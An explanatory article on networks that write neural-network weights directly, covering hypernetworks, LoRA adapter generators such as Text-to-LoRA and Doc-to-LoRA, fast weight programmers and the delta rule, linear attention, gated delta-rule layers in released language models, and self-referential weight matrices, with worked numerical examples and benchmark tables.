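# Networks that write weight changes directly instead of generating training data

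## What does it mean for a network to write weights directly?

Direct weight writing is a method of changing a neural network's weights, the many numbers it computes with, by having a network output the new values. Weights are normally set by training, which runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. Direct weight writing needs no examples at the moment of the change. Instead, a second network, or in some designs the same one, takes in a task description, a document or a stream of inputs and outputs new weights. The idea dates from the early 1990s. In 2025 and 2026, several groups built versions for large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots, and some of these take less than a second per update.

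### Weights, training and prompts

A language model's weights are stored in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Software splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the vectors it receives by its matrices and passes the results to the next layer. Changing the entries of a matrix changes the model's output for the same text.

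Gradient descent is the standard procedure for finding good weights. The training program runs the model on an example, measures the error in its output, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce that error, and moves each one a small step in that direction. It then repeats this with the next example. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a model after its main training, using a smaller set of examples chosen for one purpose. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes these examples as pairs, such as an article and its summary, or a question in plain English and the matching database command. Full fine-tuning produces a change with as many values as the model has weights. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, each new task requires another 350 gigabytes of storage.

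In-context learning avoids all this by changing no weights. The user puts the instructions, examples or document into the prompt, and the model uses them only while they stay there, so the user has to supply them again in the next conversation. Long prompts take a lot of memory, because the model must keep intermediate results for every token. They also take time, because the model compares tokens with one another, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) measured more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory when a model with about 2 billion weights answered a question about a 128,000-token text.

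### Two routes from a text to changed weights

Suppose a company wants its model to know a product manual without including the manual in every prompt. It can turn the manual into training examples and train the model on them with gradient descent, or it can use a network that takes the manual as input and outputs the change to the model's weights in one go.

Context distillation is the tidiest form of the data-mediated route. It uses two copies of the same model. The teacher copy has the manual $c$ in its prompt and the student copy does not. Both get the same question $x$, and gradient descent adjusts the student until its probabilities for each possible answer $y$ match the teacher's:

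$$\min_{\theta_c} \; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\,\|\,p_{\theta_c}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the original weights and $\theta_c$ is the student's changed weights. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. With a single question, the student tends to overfit, learning that answer and little else about the manual. So in practice a language model first generates many questions about the text, the teacher answers them, and the student trains on the whole set. Each new manual requires its own questions and gradient steps.

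Direct weight writing replaces that round of training with a network $H$, which has its own weights $\phi$ and maps the text $c$ to a weight change. The updated model is $\theta_c = \theta + H_\phi(c)$. Computing $H_\phi(c)$ takes one forward pass, a single run of the input through the network, with no gradients.

The network $H$ learns to do this through meta-training, a one-off training run over a great many texts or tasks that enables it to produce updates for new ones. For Doc-to-LoRA, Charakorn and colleagues kept the context-distillation objective almost unchanged. They applied it to a large collection of documents, each with its own generated questions and answers, and used gradient descent to adjust $\phi$ instead of a separate $\theta_c$ for each document. The base model, whose behaviour the updates are meant to change, stays frozen, and the error signal passes back through the generated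 weights into $H$.

Examples and gradients are therefore still used, but at an earlier stage, when the network is meta-trained, and "directly" describes only the update itself. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* presents this as amortisation, in which the developer meta-trains the network once and each later update takes little compute. The meta-training can be extensive. For *SHINE*, a system that also turns documents into weight changes, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) pretrained their network on 6 billion tokens before a further stage on questions and answers. Gradient descent can also fit whatever examples it gets, while a meta-trained network applies a procedure it learned from its training collection, which will probably work worse on material unlike anything in that collection.

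A method can update a model quickly without writing the weights directly. Test-time training, for instance, updates a model while it is in use, but as Liu and colleagues point out, it typically computes the update by gradient-based optimisation.

### Hypernetworks, and why they do not emit a whole model

*HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016) introduced the term hypernetwork for a network that outputs the weights of another network, called the main network. In ordinary training, gradient descent adjusts the main network's weights directly. With a hypernetwork, as *A Brief Review of Hypernetworks in Deep Learning* (2023) explains, gradient descent adjusts the hypernetwork's weights, and the hypernetwork generates the main network's weights. According to *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026), the learning signal is how well the main network performs with the generated weights. The hypernetwork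 usually has no correct weights to imitate.

In an early experiment, Ha and colleagues used a hypernetwork to generate most of the weights of a small network that classified images of handwritten digits. The hypernetwork had 4,240 trainable weights and generated all 12,544 weights in the classifier's largest layer from a vector of four numbers. The classifier reached 99.24% accuracy, compared with 99.28% for the same network trained in the normal way. At least in that small network, the weights held far less independent information than 12,544 separately chosen values would.

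This is hard to scale up because the hypernetwork's last layer needs a connection from each of its inputs to each value it emits. *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a task description into weight changes. Its last layer takes 512 inputs by default, so each emitted value requires 512 weights. A single matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models with about 7 billion weights, has 16.8 million entries. Emitting it this way would take about 8.6 billion connections, more than the entire model contains. Emitting all 7 billion weights would take about 3.6 trillion.

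Ha and colleagues had already run into this at a much smaller scale. When they tried to generate full matrices for a recurrent network (which processes a sequence one step at a time), memory use rose in proportion to the length of the vector that fed the last layer. They settled for generating one scaling factor per row of an existing matrix. The obstacle is practical, since a hypernetwork can also generate a large matrix in tiles, using the same output layer for each. Liu and colleagues object that pieces generated separately miss the dependencies between them, and they call generating parameters for every module of a large model "prohibitively expensive". Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, describe a remedy that predates the word "hypernetwork", in which a network outputs two short vectors and multiplies them to form a matrix.

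### LoRA

That remedy, in a slightly more general form, is how nearly all the recent systems for language models work. They generate adapters. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a frozen base model and can come out again. Early adapters were little modules slotted between existing layers, and *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) describes a hypernetwork that produced modules of this kind from a written description. The current standard is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues designed for ordinary gradient training. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

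$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Most implementations also multiply $BA$ by a constant, which affects only its strength. The rank of the change, meaning the number of independent directions it can act on, is at most $r$. $A$ first reduces an input vector to $r$ numbers, and $B$ then maps those numbers to the output. With $r = 1$, the change can respond to one feature of the input and add one fixed pattern to the output, at varying strength. With $r = 8$, it can respond to eight features and add eight patterns.

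LoRA represents the change to a $d \times k$ weight matrix as the product of a $d \times r$ matrix and an $r \times k$ matrix, so it needs $r(d + k)$ numbers instead of $d \times k$. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at rank 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Text-to-LoRA's main test case was Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with roughly 7 billion weights. The adapters changed two matrices in each of its 32 layers, the query and value projections, which are part of the attention mechanism that moves information between tokens. The query projection is 4,096 by 4,096, so a rank-8 change to it takes 65,536 numbers. The value projection has 4,096 inputs but only 1,024 outputs, so the same kind of change takes 40,960. The total over 32 layers is 3,407,872, which matches the 3.4 million that Charakorn and colleagues report and is about one number for every two thousand weights in the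 model.

Even 3.4 million outputs with 512 connections each would require a last layer of 1.7 billion weights. Text-to-LoRA needs far fewer, with 55 million trainable weights in its largest version, because it reuses a single output layer for every layer of the base model. An extra input specifies which layer and which matrix it is producing.

Hu and colleagues hypothesised that so small a change can be enough because the changes a model needs to adapt to a task have low rank. On GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two sufficed, where a full matrix could have a rank of 12,288. That is decent evidence for the tasks they tried, which included summarising conversations and writing database queries, but a pretrained model plausibly half has those skills already. The result doesn't establish how many new facts a low-rank change can hold. Doc-to-LoRA splits a long document into chunks and gives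 each chunk additional rank, which allows for the possibility that a low-rank change may not hold enough.

LoRA is also easy to undo, because subtracting $BA$ restores the original matrix, apart from rounding error. One base model can therefore be used with many adapters in turn. Hu and colleagues cut the file for one GPT-3 task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by storing only the adapter.

### Sorting the designs

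Designs that write weights differ in what does the writing, in what it writes, and in how long the change lasts.

The network that writes the weights may be separate from the one it changes, as in Text-to-LoRA. In a fast weight programmer, the oldest of the designs, a network with fixed "slow" weights modifies the "fast" weights of another at every step of the input. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) removed this division with a matrix that generates the changes to its own entries. The document systems fall between a separate network and a self-modifying one. Doc-to-LoRA has a separate hypernetwork of 309 million weights, but its input is the frozen base model's internal activity while that model processes the document. SHINE relies more on the base model, reusing its frozen weights as the main part of the hypernetwork.

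The network can output a full matrix (rare, for the reasons above), a low-rank change or a set of scaling factors. *Transformer-Squared* (Sun, Cetin and Tang, 2025), usually written Transformer², uses scaling factors. Any matrix is a sum of simple components, each with a strength called its singular value, and Transformer² turns those strengths up or down. Adjusting a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix this way takes 4,096 numbers, a sixteenth of what LoRA uses at rank 8.

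Written weights last for different lengths of time. The recurrent hypernetwork of 2016 produced new scaling factors at every step. A fast weight programmer accumulates changes over a sequence, typically starting from a matrix of zeros, and a LoRA adapter stays until someone removes it.

| Design | What does the writing | What it writes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent hypernetwork (2016) | A small separate network | Scaling factors for matrix rows | One token |
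| Fast weight programmer | A separate slow network | Usually a rank-one change per token, added up | One sequence |
| Self-referential weight matrix | The matrix itself | Low-rank changes to itself at each token | One sequence |
| Text-to-LoRA | A separate hypernetwork | A low-rank adapter | Until removed |
| Doc-to-LoRA | A separate hypernetwork fed by the base model | A low-rank adapter | Until removed |
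| SHINE | The base model plus trained additions | A low-rank adapter | Until removed |
| Transformer² | The base model's first pass over the prompt | Scaling factors for singular values | One prompt or task |

Transformer² fits this scheme least well because it selects or combines existing updates more than it writes new ones. Its developers train a handful of "expert" sets of scaling factors in advance by reinforcement learning (training on a score for each answer instead of on example answers). At the time of use, the system picks one set or blends several.

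### Writing an update and choosing what to learn

Most adapter generators can produce a weight change but can't decide what it should be about, so they don't teach themselves, although descriptions of them can suggest that they do. A person writes the task description for Text-to-LoRA and picks the document for Doc-to-LoRA or SHINE. Sakana AI presents Text-to-LoRA and Doc-to-LoRA as a way for end-users to specialise a model "via simple text inputs".

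More recent applications keep the same division of labour. *Parametric Skills* (2026) converts a written description of a skill into an adapter. *vSFT* (2026) comes closer to continuous learning, because an agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps) updates its weights repeatedly as it works. But each update responds to a supervisor's verbal feedback, so that feedback determines what the agent learns about.

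The self-referential matrix has somewhat more freedom. At each step it generates the pattern to store, the place to store it and a learning rate that sets how strongly to store it, all of which Irie and colleagues call "self-invented". But its inputs still come from outside, and gradient descent set its starting values by training it on tasks that people selected. Transformer² also makes its own choice, but from a set of options that its developers defined.

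Conversely, a model that writes its own training examples, or self-edits, influences what it learns but leaves the weight change to gradient descent. A developer could combine the two abilities by having one model select or compose texts and a hypernetwork turn each into an adapter. Since adapter generators accept plain text, the connecting program could be short. Selecting the texts would be the hard part, because a hypernetwork meta-trained to absorb whatever document it receives has not been trained to distinguish documents worth absorbing from false or useless ones.

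## How does one network change another's weights at every step?

In a fast weight programmer, a slow network with fixed, trained weights changes the weights of a fast network at each step of a sequence, such as each token of a text. The fast network then produces the output for that step. Jürgen Schmidhuber described the design in a technical report in March 1991 and a journal article in 1992.

Rapidly changing weights were about a decade old by 1991. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) traces them to Christoph von der Malsburg, who in 1981 defined a connection's effective strength as a slow weight multiplied by a fast one. In 1987, Hinton and Plaut added together two sets of weights with different learning rates. Neither system had a network that learned how to change the fast weights. The 2021 paper dates that step to 1991, and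 Schmidhuber is partly claiming priority for his own work.

One motive for the design, according to Irie and Gershman, was to let more of a network's numbers change from step to step. A recurrent network of the time carried its memory in a vector. If that vector had 100 numbers, connecting them to one another took a matrix of 10,000 trained weights, but only the 100 numbers changed at each step. Fast weights make the matrix itself the memory, so all 10,000 numbers can change.

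### Writing with two vectors

In present-day notation, the slow network multiplies the input vector $x_t$ by three trained matrices and one trained vector:

$$k_t = W_K x_t, \quad v_t = W_V x_t, \quad q_t = W_Q x_t, \quad \beta_t = \sigma(w_\beta \cdot x_t)$$

The value $v_t$ is the content to store, and the key $k_t$ works as the address to store it under. The query $q_t$ is the address to read from. The learning rate $\beta_t$ sets how strongly to write, and the function $\sigma$ keeps it between 0 and 1. (The 1991 version had no learning rate and used the input itself as the query.)

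To write, the system forms the outer product $v_t k_t^\top$, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$-th number of the value times the $j$-th number of the key. This solves the output-size problem. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the slow network outputs two vectors with 8,192 numbers in total, which determine all 16.8 million entries of the change. At 512 connections per output, that takes 4.2 million connections, compared with 8.6 billion if the network output every entry separately.

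This saving limits each write to a rank-one change, because it uses a single outer product. Several writes over a sequence can add up to a change of higher rank. If the fast weights start at zero and the system adds eight outer products, the result is the product of a matrix with eight columns (the values) and a matrix with eight rows (the keys), which is the form $BA$ of a rank-8 LoRA adapter.

The network reads from its weight matrix by multiplying it by a query, $y_t = W_t q_t$. If the matrix stores a single key-value pair, the result is $(v k^\top) q = v\,(k \cdot q)$, the value scaled by how well the query matches the key.

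### Adding and correcting

The simplest update rule adds each outer product to whatever the matrix already holds:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

The delta rule first looks up what the matrix currently returns for the new key, and writes only the difference:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

Widrow and Hoff published the delta rule in 1960 as a way to train simple circuits. Schlag and colleagues used the rule inside the network, where the slow network supplies the target, the input and the learning rate at every step.

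In a small example, each value is a single number and each key has two entries, so $W$ is a row of two numbers, starting at $(0, 0)$. Storing 3 under the key $(1, 0)$ gives $W = (3, 0)$ by either rule (with $\beta = 1$). If the input then assigns 5 to the same key, the additive rule gives $W = (8, 0)$, and the key returns 8, the sum of the old and new values. The delta rule retrieves the old 3 and adds only the difference of 2, so $W$ becomes $(5, 0)$ and the key returns 5. With $\beta = 0.5$ for this second write, the key would return 4, halfway between old and new.

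The delta rule is also one step of gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v_t - W k_t \rVert^2$. The gradient of this error is a one-line formula, so the system can compute it without a backward pass through the model. Irie and Gershman derive the corresponding quantity for the additive rule, $-v_t^\top W k_t$, which has no minimum. Repeating the same write with the additive rule therefore makes the stored value grow without limit, while with the delta rule it converges to the target.

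The example assumes keys of length one. With a longer key, a write at $\beta = 1$ overshoots, so the keys' scale has to be controlled. Schlag and colleagues divided each key and query by the sum of its entries, and their language models diverged without this step. Irie and Gershman now recommend scaling keys and queries to length one. They also let $\beta$ go up to 2, which makes some overshooting deliberate. Writing 0 with $\beta = 2$ over a stored 3 leaves −3, so the layer can flip the sign of a stored value back and forth, which it can't do with $\beta$ capped at 1.

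### Interference and capacity

Both writes so far used the same key. Keys usually differ but overlap, so a write under one key changes what the matrix returns for another.

Start again from $W = (3, 0)$ and use the delta rule to store 1 under the key $(0.6, 0.8)$. The matrix already returns $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ for this key, although nothing was ever stored there. The gap is −0.8, and the update is

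$$W = (3, 0) - 0.8 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.52, -0.64)$$

The new key now returns exactly 1, but the first key returns 2.52 instead of 3. The first key's value changes by the correction times the overlap between the two keys, $-0.8 \times 0.6 = -0.48$. Under the additive rule, the first key would return 3.6 instead of 3, and the new key would return 2.8 instead of 1.

Orthogonal keys (keys at right angles) don't interfere because they have no overlap, but $d$ dimensions have room for only $d$ of them. For overlapping keys, a matrix that returns every value correctly may still exist. In the example it is $(3, -1)$, and writing the two pairs repeatedly would approach it, with the first key returning about 2.83 after the second round. But the network normally reads a text only once. A third key, such as $(0, 1)$, could not be given a value of its own, because only $(3, -1)$ satisfies the first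 two pairs and it returns −1 for that key.

Schlag and colleagues tested the limit by giving small models between 20 and 600 random key–value pairs, then asking for the value of one key. With additive writing and 64-dimensional keys, errors began at about 60 pairs. Expanding the keys before writing raised the limit. The expansion sets negative numbers to zero and multiplies pairs of entries, so that different keys tend to have different non-zero entries. With keys expanded to 128, 256 and 384 dimensions, errors began near 128, 256 and 384 pairs respectively. Standard attention did better than all of these versions, but it also had trouble converging above 500 pairs.

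A second test checked whether the models could overwrite old values. They received 40 pairs drawn from only 20 keys, so that many keys got a new value partway through, and the right answer was always the latest one. The models had enough room for all 20 keys, but additive writing still failed. Of the rules compared, models learned the task best with the delta rule.

### Linear attention is the same computation

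Fast weight programmers would probably be a historical footnote if they hadn't turned out to match a kind of transformer. The transformer is the architecture of nearly all large language models, and its attention layers also compute queries, keys and values. They keep the keys and values of all tokens so far as the columns of two growing matrices, $K_t$ and $V_t$, and compute

$$y_t = V_t\,\mathrm{softmax}(K_t^\top q_t)$$

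The product $K_t^\top q_t$ is a list of scores, one per token, that measure how well each token's key matches the query. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one and exaggerates the differences between them. The output is the weighted average of the values.

Schlag and colleagues first remove the softmax. What remains is a product of three matrices, and the order of multiplication is free:

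$$y_t = V_t\,(K_t^\top q_t) = (V_t K_t^\top)\,q_t = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^\top\Big)\,q_t = W_t q_t$$

The sum in brackets grows by one outer product per token, so $W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$, which is the additive rule. The trained matrices that compute keys, values and queries are the slow network. In the earlier example, attention without softmax gives both stored tokens a score of 1 and returns $3 + 5 = 8$, as before. With softmax it would return the average of the two values, 4. To return only the latest value, a transformer has to tell the two tokens apart some other way, such as by their positions.

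Practical linear attention replaces the softmax instead of just dropping it. It passes keys and queries through a function $\phi$ that makes their entries positive, and divides the output by the total score. The same rearrangement works, with a second running sum for the division:

$$y_t = \frac{W_t\,\phi(q_t)}{z_t \cdot \phi(q_t)}, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t\,\phi(k_t)^\top, \qquad z_t = z_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)$$

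The 1991 system had no such division, so Schlag and colleagues say the equivalence holds "apart from normalisation". Irie and Gershman note that later linear models work well without normalisation. The algebra in the 2021 paper wasn't entirely new. Katharopoulos and colleagues had derived the step-by-step form of linear attention in 2020, and Ba and colleagues had related a variant of fast weights to attention in 2016. The 2021 paper added a diagnosis that follows from the equivalence, that linear attention has a fixed capacity and a poor rule for overwriting.

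The equivalence doesn't extend to standard attention with its softmax. Standard attention needs more computation per token as the text gets longer, while a fast weight matrix stays the same size and needs the same computation at the millionth token as at the first. Irie and Gershman point out that without the softmax, a transformer can store keys and values forever and still compute nothing that a fixed-size matrix couldn't. The softmax lets standard attention pick one item sharply out of a very long list.

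### What the delta rule gained

Schlag and colleagues then trained language models on WikiText-103, about 103 million words of Wikipedia articles, varying only the update rule between models. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better.

| Model | Update rule | Test perplexity, 40 million weights | Test perplexity, 90 million weights |
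|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | none (softmax attention) | 34.1 | 29.6 |
| Linear transformer | additive | 38.3 | 33.0 |
| DeltaNet | delta | 35.5 | 31.5 |

The delta rule closed about two thirds of the gap to standard attention in the smaller model and somewhat under half in the larger one. It was only slightly slower, processing 63,000 words per second compared with 66,000.

These models saw only a few hundred words at a time. When Schlag and colleagues let the fast weights carry over from one stretch of text to the next, the additive model broke down, with a perplexity above 260, while DeltaNet reached 29.4. Transformer-XL, a transformer built to carry over memory, reached 65.5 with a memory of the same size and 30.1 with eight times as much. With about 48 times as much memory, it did better than DeltaNet, reaching 25.5.

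The delta rule also helped models whose keys had enough dimensions for the whole text, so limited capacity may not fully explain its benefit. Doubling the dimensions brought no benefit. Schlag and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word may require exact retrieval less often than their artificial tests did. If so, the delta rule helps mostly by replacing outdated content rather than by saving space.

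All this was at a very small scale, and the method was hard to scale up. Training a large model efficiently requires processing many tokens in parallel, but each delta write depends on the matrix left by the previous ones. Yang and colleagues found a parallel algorithm for the delta rule in 2024. As Irie and Gershman describe this family of methods, the software splits the text into chunks, processes the tokens within each chunk in parallel as attention would, and passes the fast weight matrix from one chunk to the next.

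### Forgetting on purpose

The delta rule clears old content one key at a time. When a new document starts in the middle of a sequence, clearing most of the matrix at once would be better. Many recent designs therefore include a decay factor, or gate, which scales down the whole matrix before each write.

Decay alone weakens every stored value, including those that don't need updating. Schlag and colleagues compare their delta rule with one by Peng and colleagues that fades old content by the same proportion in which it writes new content. Suppose $W = (3, 7)$, with 3 stored under the key $(1, 0)$ and 7 under $(0, 1)$, and the system writes 5 under the second key with $\beta = 0.5$. Both rules change the second value to 6. The fading rule also cuts the first value to 1.5, while the delta rule leaves it at 3.

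Gated DeltaNet uses both mechanisms, with a decay factor $\lambda_t$ between 0 and 1 that the slow network also computes at each step:

$$W_t = \lambda_t W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \lambda_t W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

*Gated Delta Networks* (2024) reports that, on language tasks, its model associates keys with values better than Mamba2, a popular design with decay but no correction, and clears its memory more flexibly than plain DeltaNet. Irie and Gershman advise trying versions with and without decay on other problems, because decay hurt performance in some game environments in their unpublished experiments.

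Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refines the gate by giving each entry of the key its own decay factor, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes. Factors of 1 and 0.1 would turn the matrix $(3, 7)$ into $(3, 0.7)$, preserving the first feature while the second fades. A single $\beta$ still controls the strength of the write.

### Fast weights in released models

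Several large language models released since September 2025 use gated delta-rule layers. An early one, Qwen3-Next from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 80 billion weights and uses 3 billion of them for each token. Of its 48 layers, 36 use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, and 12 use full attention. According to vLLM (2025), a project that makes software for running language models, the linear attention is for efficiency on long texts and the full attention is for "high-fidelity reasoning".

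The fast memory is small, based on the details in Qwen's model card. Each Gated DeltaNet layer has 32 fast weight matrices of 128 by 128, which makes 18.9 million changing numbers across 36 layers. Each matrix has room for 128 orthogonal keys, while the model accepts 262,144 tokens without special settings. The 12 attention layers store 12,288 numbers per token, or 3.2 billion at that length. So the fast weights can hardly store a long text word for word, and the attention layers presumably do most of the exact lookup.

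On RULER, a set of retrieval and tracking tasks in long texts, Qwen3-Next scored 93.5 at 256,000 tokens and 80.3 at a million. An older Qwen model with full attention and nearly three times as many weights scored 91.0 and 84.5. Qwen also claims that Qwen3-Next has ten times the throughput of its 32-billion-weight model on texts above 32,000 tokens. Fast weights can't explain all of that gain, because the 32-billion-weight model uses all its weights for every token, while Qwen3-Next uses only some of them.

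Marie (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, judged that Qwen3-Next underperformed that same 32-billion-weight model in practice, and pointed out that it had trained on 15 trillion tokens against 36 trillion. In Qwen's own table, Qwen3-Next is ahead on all but one benchmark, but the older model's reasoning mode was switched off. Alibaba kept the design for Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, which has 397 billion weights and uses Gated DeltaNet in 45 of its 60 layers. The Decoder reported that Qwen3.5 trailed GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in reasoning and coding.

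Finished products differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to reveal much about one component. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative test in *Kimi Linear*. They used the same recipe to train a 48-billion-weight model that mixes Kimi Delta Attention with full attention, and a counterpart with only full attention. The mixed model did better on every task they evaluated. It needed up to 75% less memory for stored keys and values, and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. Moonshot was testing its own design, and because the mixed model still used some full attention, the result doesn't show that fast weights could replace attention altogether.

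Moonshot later used the same layers in Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, 104 billion of them active per token. According to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reported that at launch it ranked first among open models on Artificial Analysis's index of benchmark results. A model that uses these layers can evidently be competitive, whatever they contribute to its performance.

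### Why the change doesn't last

A conversation doesn't permanently change any of these models. Each one updates its fast weights as it reads and normally discards them when the sequence ends, so a product manual in the prompt would have no effect on the next conversation.

This kind of weight writing therefore functions more like in-context learning than fine-tuning, and can even be the same process as in-context learning. Irie and Gershman review a construction by von Oswald and colleagues, who chose slow weights by hand so that an additive fast weight layer carries out a step of gradient descent on example pairs in its input. The layer then predicts the answer for a new case as a linear model would after the same training step. This proves that such a layer can learn from examples within a sequence, although trained language models needn't work that way.

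Software can save the fast weights and load them again later. Similarly, services already store and reuse intermediate results when many requests begin with the same long text. Kimi (2026) reported that this reuse was harder with Kimi Delta Attention and that Moonshot had written a new implementation for it. With ordinary attention, the software can cut a stored list of keys and values at any token. A fast weight matrix blends all the tokens, so the software can resume only from points where it saved a copy.

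A saved matrix would still be a poor substitute for an adapter. Once the model resumes, every new token writes into the same limited space, and decay keeps shrinking the stored values. At a steady decay factor of 0.999, about 37% of a stored value remains after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.05% after 8,000. Training also prepares the slow network to write what helps with the rest of the current text, which may be quite different from what is worth keeping permanently.

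## Can a weight matrix rewrite itself?

The slow weights of a fast weight programmer stay fixed after training, so the rule that updates its fast weights at each token can't change. If its keys work badly for some inputs, only more gradient descent will fix them.

A second programmer could rewrite the slow weights of the first, as researchers proposed in 2021 with DeltaDelta Net. But Irie and colleagues point out that the top programmer in such a stack always has a fixed matrix. A self-referential weight matrix needs no programmer above it because it generates changes to all of its own entries, including those that generate the changes.

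### The version of 1993

The idea first appeared in a technical report by Schmidhuber in November 1992. Schmidhuber (1993), in *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight-Change Algorithm*, gave every connection of a recurrent network a binary address. With 10,000 connections, an address takes 14 bits. The network has 14 output units for selecting a weight to read, and the value of that weight arrives at a special input unit one step later. Another 14 output units, whose activity is the vector $\mathrm{mod}(t)$, select a weight to change, and one more output, $\Delta$, sets the size of the change:

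$$w_{ij}(t+1) = w_{ij}(t) + \Delta(t)\; g\big(\lVert \mathrm{adr}(w_{ij}) - \mathrm{mod}(t) \rVert^2\big)$$

The function $g$ is close to 1 when the selected address matches the address of $w_{ij}$, and close to 0 otherwise. The network also receives its own errors as input. Since the weights that compute $\mathrm{mod}$ and $\Delta$ have addresses too, the network can change how it changes its weights.

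This was impractically slow. The network changes about one weight per step, so going through 10,000 weights once takes 10,000 steps. Finding good starting weights by gradient descent is worse, because the training algorithm has to track how each current weight depends on each starting weight, which takes 100 million numbers for the same network. In *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, Schmidhuber gives the computation per step as proportional to $n^2 \log n$ for $n$ connections. He also warns of many local minima, where gradient descent gets stuck even though better settings exist. Neither paper reports an experiment. Schmidhuber called the design a thought experiment, meant to show that such networks are possible.

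### One matrix that generates its own updates

In 2022 Irie and colleagues replaced the addresses with keys and outer products, so that a single write can affect the whole matrix. At each step, the layer multiplies its input $x_t$ by the current matrix and cuts the result into four parts, an output $y_t$, a key $k_t$, a query $q_t$ and a learning rate $\beta_t$:

$$y_t,\; k_t,\; q_t,\; \beta_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(x_t)$$

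It then reads the same matrix twice more, once with the key and once with the query:

$$\bar v_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(k_t), \qquad v_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(q_t)$$

Finally it multiplies the difference between the two results by the key and adds the product to the matrix:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t - \bar v_t)\,\phi(k_t)^\top$$

Here $\phi$ is the softmax, and $\sigma$ limits the learning rate as before. If the input and output each have 64 numbers, the matrix has 64 columns and 193 rows, of which 64 produce the output, 64 the key, 64 the query and one the learning rate. In practice the layer uses four learning rates, one for each of these four groups of rows.

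The last equation is the delta rule with a different source for the target. In DeltaNet, fixed slow weights produce the value to store, whereas here the value is the matrix's own output for the query. Each write therefore moves the matrix's output for the key closer to its output for the query.

A small example shows how a matrix can change its own update rule. The example omits $\phi$ and covers only two rows of a two-column matrix. The output row is $(3, 7)$ and the learning-rate row is $(0, 2)$. The input $(1, 0)$ selects the first column, which gives an output of 3 and a learning rate of $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. If the other rows return the key $(1, 0)$ and the query $(0, 1)$, the write moves the first column halfway towards the second, so the output row becomes $(5, 7)$ and the learning-rate row becomes $(1, 2)$. When the same input comes again, the output is 5 instead of 3, and the learning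 rate for the next write is $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73, instead of 0.5.

Gradient descent trains only the starting matrix $W_0$ in such a layer and the ordinary layers around it. The ordinary layers stay fixed after training. A normal fast weight matrix can start from zeros, but a self-referential one can't, because it would return zero for both the key and the query, and the difference between them would always be zero.

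### What the 2022 experiments found

DeltaNet is the most useful baseline for these experiments because its main difference from the self-modifying matrix is that it can't change how it updates its weights. Irie and colleagues first compared the two on few-shot image classification, using handwritten characters (Omniglot) or photographs (Mini-ImageNet). The model sees one or five labelled examples of each of five classes, then labels a new image. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The second experiment switched from characters to photographs partway through a sequence without telling the model. The third used six video games from ProcGen, which generates new levels automatically. One agent trained on all six games by reinforcement learning, then played levels it had not seen.

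| Test | Self-referential matrix | DeltaNet | Another baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, 1 example per class | 97.4% | 97.2% | 99.1% (SNAIL) |
| Photographs, 1 example per class | 47.0% | 47.0% | 45.1% (SNAIL) |
| Photographs, 5 examples per class | 61.4% | 62.7% | 55.2% (SNAIL) |
| Photographs after a switch from characters | 53.3% | 50.4% | none |
| Six games, unseen levels (normalised score) | 20.0 | 18.6 | 15.3 (no self-modification) |

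SNAIL is a transformer-like model from 2018. HyperTransformer, a system designed specifically for few-shot learning, did better than all of these on photographs, reaching 67.1% accuracy with five examples.

Self-reference brought no clear benefit on a single task. It helped a little when the task changed, which is consistent with the matrix adapting how it adapts. In the games, the 1.4-point gap to DeltaNet is smaller than the standard deviation of either score, so it is weak evidence. The gap to the version without self-modification is larger, but it mostly reflects the benefit of having fast weights, which DeltaNet also has.

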